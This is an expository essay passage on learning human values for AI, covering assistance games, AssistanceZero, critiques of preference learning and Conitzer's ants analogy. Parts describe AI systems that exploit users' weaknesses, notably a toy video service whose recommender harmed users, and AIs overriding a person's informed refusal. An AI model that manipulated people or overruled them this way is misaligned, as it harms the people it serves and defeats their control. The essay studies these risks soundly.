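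In one example, the robot makes office supplies for a person who values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, 90 of one item is worth 45 on average, while 50 of each is always worth 50, so an uninformed robot makes 50 of each. Now suppose it can ask for θ and get a true answer. It should make only paperclips if θ is above 5/9, which happens 4/9 of the time and yields 70 on average. The same goes for staples at the other end of the range. The expected result is

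4/9 × 70 + 4/9 × 70 + 1/9 × 50 ≈ 67.8,

so the robot should ask if the question costs less than about 17.8. If it already knew that θ was above 0.6, it would make paperclips whatever the answer, and the question would be worth nothing.

In the original version, the person doesn't speak, but makes two items while the robot watches, before it makes its own. A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. If they make two staples, they gain 1.02, but the robot concludes that they like staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If they make one of each item, they gain only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses them 0.02 at first but leaves them about 4 better off overall. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to break the assumption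 that people do what is best for them at the moment.

In simulations of a robot learning a reward function from a person's routes across a grid, routes chosen to teach worked better than routes chosen to collect reward. The robot learned most when it expected the person to be fairly rational but not perfect. If it expected perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same route, and if it expected random behaviour, it could learn nothing from the route.

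CIRL still needs a model of the person, though a much smaller one. The robot has to know how someone with a given θ would act (the planner), and behaviour alone can't reveal that. The person also has to know θ. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that teaching a robot optimally may be harder than demonstrating the task, because the teacher must also think about how the robot learns.

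### Assistance games since 2016

Researchers now usually call these problems assistance games. For years they solved only very small ones, with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger one in an environment based on Minecraft, a block-building video game. The person sees the plan of a house, but the assistant doesn't, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. Each block correctly placed or removed scores a point, and each mistake loses one.

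A standard learning method produced an assistant that did almost nothing, probably because its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost it points. AssistanceZero instead learns to predict the house and the person's next action, and plans using both predictions. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate human assistance. Participants could also correct it without saying anything. For example, when it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

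These results depended on a good model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 sessions and compared several simulated builders with them. Builders modelled as near-perfectly efficient had almost finished the house after five minutes, when real people had completed 42%. A builder that only imitated the recordings predicted single actions well, but after ten minutes it had completed 41%, against 80% for real people. Combining imitation with planning came closest to how people built and produced the best assistants. The researchers used only behavioural data, with no brain data, but they studied one narrow activity. Learning how people pursue a career would take far more than 18 recordings.

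Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest training language models this way. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards replies that people rate highly. Raters generally judge one reply at a time, which discourages clarifying questions. In the proposed game, one language model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask about the task and less to gain from fooling the user.

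But the simulated users would have to be vague and mistaken in the ways real users are. The digital twins that Toubia and colleagues tested were better informed and more rational than the people they imitated. An assistant trained with users like that might not learn how to question people who are unsure or mistaken about what they want.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to learn

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to treating preferences as the target of alignment, however an AI learns them. A preference only ranks one option above another, and people construct their preferences from values such as honesty or beauty and from their reasons for acting. An AI that knows only that someone prefers a touring career to a medical one can't tell what they would think of a job in a recording studio, but it can make a good guess if it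 knows they want to perform in front of people.

People may not have some of the preferences an AI tries to learn. For example, suppose somebody can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better and yet not consider them equally good. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number. An AI that kept asking until it got a ranking might just make the person invent one.

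Preferences also change. If Susan stops wanting to tour because she learns what it pays, an AI can reasonably serve her better-informed preference. But people's preferences can drift, adapt to oppressive circumstances, or change because they deliberately take up a new way of life. The later preference is then no better informed than the earlier one, so the AI can't work out which to serve by learning more about the person.

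Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should meet the standards of its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means being a good assistant. Such an assistant would help Susan understand both of the lives she is choosing between, without pretending to know which was better. They argue that developers already do something like this, since RLHF raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

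Such an assistant doesn't have to rank Susan's possible lives, which the informed advisors couldn't do. It still has to learn what she values and what she means by words like "independence". It must also let her values develop without manipulating them, and it may need to know a lot about how her mind changes to tell the two apart. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest interpreting people's errors as the results of using limited time and attention sensibly. This would rule out the interpretation that Fred dreads diamonds and always fails to avoid them, but only by assumption.

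Much alignment research doesn't say what values are. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described them. Preferences stood in for values in 82%, and 91% didn't say whose values they meant. The figure for preferences is partly due to how the reviewers chose papers, which was by searching for work that cited four influential papers, mostly about training AI on human feedback. Some of their other categories were hard to apply. For example, annotators agreed only about 53% of the time on whether a paper described values "thickly", as part of people's social lives, or "thinly", as quantities to calculate with.

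Smart and colleagues want the field to learn from anthropology, which studies what values mean in particular communities and situations. An AI following this advice might need to know less about Susan's brain, but it would need to know much more about the people she lives among and what they expect of a doctor or a musician. Smart and colleagues also criticise researchers who replace human raters with AI models to save time and money. The same criticism would apply to training assistants with simulated users, since no actual person answers the assistant's questions.

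### Reasons for an AI to know less

Knowing people well also makes it easier to manipulate them. Gorman and Armstrong argue that an AI that is still in development, or that has limited power and isn't aligned, is safest if it knows as much as possible about what people value and as little as possible about their behaviour and irrationalities. To get its way, an AI that knows only what people value must offer them something they want, whereas one that knows only their weaknesses can only exploit them.

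In their toy video service, they also tested a system that started with users' preferences and another that started with users' susceptibility to the videos' tricks. Both were equally good at first at getting people to finish videos, but the one that started with preferences did users less harm. As it observed what they finished, though, it learned their weaknesses too, and its choices became worse for them. Both systems became more like the fully informed one, which served users badly. Limiting a system's initial information therefore protects people only as long as it can't learn the rest by watching them.

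It is also unclear how an AI could learn people's values without learning about their errors. Gorman and Armstrong want it to learn values directly instead of deducing them from behaviour, but they accept that people often don't say what they really want. To work out which statements to believe, the AI has to learn something about how people go wrong.

Yudkowsky gave a different reason for restraint in the 2004 essay that proposed CEV. In everyday life, he wrote, people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument for box B and still disagrees, his decision should stand. Yudkowsky thought people were too unreliable at extrapolating one another's wishes, and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He mentioned parents and children as an exception that society recognises.

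Yudkowsky did not apply the rule to a superintelligence. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred indignantly tells it to stop arguing, and it grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between this and shooting Fred. But his first reason for the rule still applies to any AI that extrapolates badly. Today's models capture only a small part of how people's reactions differ, so they have little justification for overruling a person who has understood what they said and refused.

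Even a very accurate AI would have to choose among many possible informed versions of Susan, who may know the same facts and still value different things. Those facts can't determine which version speaks for the actual Susan. Her present views about how to reflect might determine this, but they may conflict, and relying on them would mean she could never be wrong about how to reflect. Asking an improved Susan only raises the question of how to improve her, and her approval of the method wouldn't settle it, since a Susan brainwashed by a sect would probably endorse the sect's methods.

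Deferring to an idealised self can also leave the actual person passive. If Susan makes every choice by predicting what a better Susan would choose, and the better Susan does the same, neither of them ever decides anything. One of them eventually has to, and the actual Susan can do it now. She might learn that enough reflection would make her cruel, and decide to have nothing to do with that self. An AI that asks her leaves her free to make this decision. It can still tell her that nearly all her possible selves regret going on tour, and she would be unwise to ignore that.

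### When people give the wrong answer

CIRL assumes that the person knows their own reward function, but people often don't know what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin their paper with King Midas, who sincerely asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Park and colleagues' interviews also did little to predict how people would behave with money at stake.

In the paperclip example, suppose the robot asks only which item the person prefers and then makes 90 of it. If the answer is always right, the result is worth 67.5 on average, and if it is always wrong, 22.5. With a chance *e* of a wrong answer, the average is

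67.5 − 45*e*,

which is better than the 50 available without asking as long as *e* is below about 39%. So asking can be worthwhile even when people are quite unreliable. But the robot must know roughly how unreliable they are, and it can't find that out just by asking them. It also needs to know when they go wrong, because they may be right about paperclips and badly mistaken about marriage.

Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* describes a more serious difficulty. A superintelligence might have options that people have never imagined and that human concepts describe poorly. Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, so Conitzer imagines humans whose purpose is to do what ants want.

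In one of his stories, the humans may only give the ants information. They explain where food and predators are but can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from their colonies but may not develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. Asking the ants for permission to use the drug wouldn't help, because they couldn't understand the question.

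In another story, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, to watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about how to interpret the evidence, and Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaningful answer, since an ant that understood relativity would have to be very different from a real ant. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what was good for them more than the ants' own.

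The comparison may exaggerate the gap. Conitzer considers several kinds of powerful AI to which it would not apply. One is only slightly more intelligent than people, who could understand its proposals with enough effort and help. But he finds it hard to be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding, and points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. Another kind of AI might be far more intelligent than us but have no access to what being human is like. People would then have information it lacked, and might be able to keep supplying it.

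If Conitzer is right about the ants, knowing their minds completely would not solve the problem either. A perfect scan of an ant's brain would contain no opinion about space travel, and a perfect simulation would understand the proposal no better than the ant. Unlike ants, people can answer when an AI asks whether they want it to do things for them that they can't understand. If they say no, they may miss out on a benefit comparable to the antifungal drug.
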